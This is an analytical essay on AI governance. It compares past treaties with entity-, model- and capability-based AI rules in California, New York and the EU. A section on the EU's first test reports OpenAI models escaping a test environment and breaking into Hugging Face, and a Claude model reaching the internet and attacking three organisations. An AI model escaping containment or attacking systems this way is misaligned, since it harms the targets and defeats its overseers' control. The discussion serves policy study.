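It is hard to tell how much the treaty has reduced smoking. About a third of the world's adults used tobacco in 2000, and about a fifth do now. In *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017, Shannon Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell further where governments had fully adopted more of the treaty's main measures, such as high taxes and advertising bans. Two years later, in *The BMJ*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined cigarette consumption in 71 countries and found no evidence that the worldwide decline had sped up after 2003.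 Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose above the expected level in poorer ones, possibly because companies shifted their efforts there.

These findings are compatible. The measures probably work, but many governments might have adopted them without the treaty, and others joined it and did little. Neither study isolates the effect of Article 5.3. Comparing countries that apply it well with those that apply it badly wouldn't isolate it either, because a government willing to shut out the tobacco industry is probably willing to raise cigarette taxes anyway.

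### Chemical weapons

Banning a list of chemicals would not have been enough to prevent chemical warfare, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and defines them by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. A newly invented nerve agent is therefore illegal as soon as someone makes it to poison people, even if no official has heard of it.

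The convention also has three lists of chemicals, which determine what companies must declare and which plants inspectors may visit. Each member state must write the prohibitions into its criminal law, so they bind companies and individuals too. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check military sites and, in a normal year, around 200 commercial plants.

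The American chemical industry helped work out the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Its members made their money from plastics, medicines and pesticides, so they had little to lose from a ban on nerve gas. They could also lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. Tobacco companies can't make the same calculation, because cigarettes have no safe use.

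By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, member states had destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. But some governments have broken the rules. International investigators found that Syria used sarin and chlorine after it joined the treaty in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. The treaty has worked much better on chemical companies than on governments that want to cheat. This is a problem for Kemp's argument, because his list of "agents of doom" also includes powerful states.

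### Weather modification

ENMOD, the 1976 convention that Cremer and Kemp cite, prohibits states from attacking one another by changing the environment in ways that would have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. It doesn't regulate any industry, and it expressly allows peaceful weather modification. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could block action.

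It is also hard to credit the treaty with ending weather warfare, because the United States stopped its wartime cloud-seeding flights in 1972, four years before the treaty and after journalists had exposed them. It was never clear that the flights had produced much extra rain, so governments may have given up little of military value. The technology is still in use, and China now has a very large civilian programme to increase rainfall and suppress hail.

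ENMOD may still support the more modest claim that governments should act early. They agreed to it before any company had built a large business around weather weapons, so no industry had much reason to oppose it. It is hard to tell how much the timing mattered, though, because the weapons may not have been much good.

### When does regulation succeed?

Having few producers doesn't seem to be enough to make an industry easy to regulate. A handful of companies sell most of the world's cigarettes, and they have resisted control for decades. CFCs also came mostly from a handful of companies, but the largest came to support regulation once it promised a more profitable product. Whether companies can still make money under the new rules probably matters more than how many companies there are. For this reason, Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that governments could repeat the ozone success with climate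 change, where the costs of action would be concentrated instead of spread over many users.

Easier verification probably helped the ozone treaty as well. Officials can inspect a chemical plant and measure its output, but it is much harder to prove that an official took a tobacco lobbyist's advice. States also have to want the rule to work. The ozone treaty used money and trade restrictions to encourage compliance, while many governments depend on tobacco taxes and a few own tobacco companies.

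These four cases don't show which condition was decisive. The Montreal Protocol had substitutes, few producers, good data and strong state support, so we can't tell from its success whether all four mattered or only some. Governments may also sign treaties about things they are already prepared to give up, in which case they would have made the same decisions without the treaties. Four famous treaties aren't a fair sample either, because a proper comparison would include industries that defeated regulation before anyone could write a treaty, and fossil-fuel companies, which have delayed it for decades.

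Kemp's own proposal is the least tested. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties achieved a lot while leaving the producers' political power largely intact, and in both cases major producers eventually lobbied for the rules. Only Article 5.3 is meant to reduce an industry's influence directly, and too few governments have applied it seriously to show what it could achieve.

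## Can AI be governed by regulating companies instead of models?

The ozone treaty applies to listed chemicals, while Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty applies to a named industry. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI face a similar choice of trigger, the fact that brings somebody under the law. The three main options are how people use an AI system, the model's properties, and the kind of company that developed it.

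Use-based duties apply when someone uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or lending. Model-based duties depend on a property of the model, usually the computing power ("compute") used to train it. Entity-based duties depend on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, and can cover everything it does, including how it vets its staff.

### The case for regulating the company

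The fullest case for entity-based rules is Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their argument applies only to "frontier" AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, which five to ten American companies were developing at the time.

Some critics of use-based rules think they burden the wrong people. A Texas bill that lawmakers dropped in 2025 would have required an impact assessment whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job or a loan. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. Users are also badly placed to notice if a developer has accidentally trained a model to deceive people.

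Model-based rules at least apply to the developer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators like to use training compute because it is fairly easy to measure, it tracks capability well among models of the same type, and a high threshold spares small companies. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many bigger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month.

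Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count the compute one model uses to generate training data for another, or the compute used in a training run that fails halfway and has to restart. States could set different rules, and companies could arrange their work to stay just under the regulatory threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign spy steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its own safety committee. It might also run dozens of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold. They compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time, by contrast, because a medicine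 rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

One illustrative proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, so nobody would need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

An obvious criticism is that spending is also a proxy for danger, and a less direct one than compute. A company could spend $1 billion on mediocre models while a rival that spent less built a dangerous one. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities and keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities well enough to decide whom a law covers, and that a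 company would have a reason not to look for them if finding them brought it under the law. Their reply is good when the developer runs the tests but weaker if the government does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate AI companies so that the rules fit a fast-changing technology, not to make the companies less powerful. They take no position on whether the rules should be as light as regular disclosure or as strict as the inspection of nuclear power plants. Kemp wants to curtail the companies' political power, which a disclosure rule would barely affect.

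Regulating companies could make them more powerful. A plan in Lawfare, a legal publication, would put all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation whose rules have the force of law. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, and the plan relies on the body's internal governance and a supervising agency to prevent that. Kemp's citizens' juries would also target companies, but they would take some decisions away from them.

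### What the laws cover now

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework, so a company's revenue matters only if it has also crossed the compute threshold.

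An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, and the two now have the same compute threshold. The amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services now has the power to write detailed rules, according to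 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department already supervises banks and insurers, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison may be tested in practice.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, estimates that 5 to 15 providers worldwide have models above the EU threshold. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2025), the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its reach or test results, and a provider can argue that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous.

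The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Turnover affects the size of the fine but doesn't determine which companies have duties.

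These laws mostly require companies to plan, disclose and report. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That complaint applies whatever criterion decides which developers a law covers.

### Three invented companies

Suppose there are three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder is a large developer that has released a model. Birch is a small company that has adapted a strong open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and modify. Cedar is a rich company that has built a powerful system it uses only internally. Cedar needed relatively little training compute because it has better algorithms and lets the system work on each problem for longer.

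| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²² of its own, added to a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Annual revenue | $9 billion | $5 million | $20 billion |
| AI research spending | $6 billion | $2 million | $3 billion |
| Above 10²⁶ operations? | Yes | No | No |
| Above $500 million revenue? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Above $1 billion research spending? | Yes | No | Yes |

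All three tests cover Alder. The revenue test also covers Cedar, but on its own it would cover supermarkets and airlines too, so lawmakers have to combine it with a criterion specific to AI. California and New York combine it with compute, and neither state's law covers Cedar, despite its $20 billion in revenue. In the EU, Cedar is above the compute threshold, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer hasn't released. Only the research-spending test covers Cedar without also covering supermarkets.

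Cedar could try to avoid that test by splitting its research among five subsidiaries that spend $600 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own.

Birch falls outside all three tests, even if it has removed the safeguards from the model it downloaded. EU guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took more than 10²⁶ operations, whether Birch had trained a frontier model under California's SB 53 might be disputed, because the law counts the compute used for later modifications together with that of the original training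 run.

### The EU's first test

Europe already has a real case that resembles Cedar's. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report, a research model that the company used only internally had the largest confirmed role. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

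OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

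Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the Act's reporting duties, because OpenAI hadn't released the model and was evaluating it internally. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, though a company might not have to report a similar incident in future.

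Whether the exemption applies may depend on what counts as use. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reads it as covering only the time before any deployment, even inside the company. On that reading, a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research may already have duties, although Apollo grants that the law is less certain for general-purpose models. According to Stanciuc, the Commission may also argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

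An entity-based rule would avoid most of this dispute. If the law required large developers to contain their systems and report every break-in, it wouldn't matter whether they had released the model. SB 53 partly does this, since it applies as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model. But it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. Regulating companies would cover such cases only if their duties were broad enough.

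### If one company slows down

A common objection is that rivals will overtake any company that a government restrains. Anthropic voluntarily took that risk when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

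Anthropic's decision doesn't oblige its competitors to wait. A law could bind every large developer at once, so the fear of being overtaken is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary restraint. Many people in the industry seem to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow everyone down.

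Even a rule that applies to every company might achieve less than its supporters hope. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had suggested could greatly reduce the risk.

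### Models that anyone can download

Restraining the leading companies also does little about Birch. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, so a free model may be able to help someone build a biological weapon within a year or so of the first model that can. Regulators can't recall a free model once it has been released.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about subsidiaries. They reply that governments would still need to supervise the most advanced developers, whose systems may be dangerous in new ways. They admit they have no very good answer for less advanced models. They argue that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

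Supporters of regulating companies could also reply that if dangerous abilities appear first in a few large companies, requiring those companies to report them would give everyone else some months' warning. That is enough time to fix software or warn hospitals, though probably not to build new vaccine factories. In the long run, the Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better guide than banking law, because it provides for inspections of selected industrial plants but makes the prohibited conduct illegal for everyone.

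### Companies in other countries

A government can regulate foreign companies that want to sell to its citizens, which is how the EU AI Act applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. It has much less power over a Chinese developer that sells only at home, or a military laboratory that sells nothing. If the United States restrained its own companies for long enough, Chinese companies could overtake them.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project accept this point but draw a different conclusion from it than most opponents of regulation do. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution doubts that governments could enforce one, arguing that AI development is harder to verify than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses (Koonin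 2026).

The objection is strongest against rules that slow companies down. Requiring developers to protect their algorithms from spies would instead help a country keep its lead. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that model-based rules can easily omit this kind of duty.

### Limiting capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on what AI can do, whichever company develops it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. He proposed perplexity as a main yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It is another way of expressing pretraining "loss", and lower is better. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects progress from better algorithms, so a METR researcher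 quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than compute alone.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal but raised three problems with using pretraining loss as its measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that companies could shift a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning,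 which may be the more dangerous way to improve models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had made a similar complaint about training compute a year earlier. A better measure would help, but someone would still have to check the measurements. Competitors would also find it hard to keep a promise that requires the first company to reach a limit to wait while the others catch up.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. To measure the last, an inspector would have to examine how a company works as well as its models. Amodei wants the law to allow such inspections by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this as one of five principles for legislation in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
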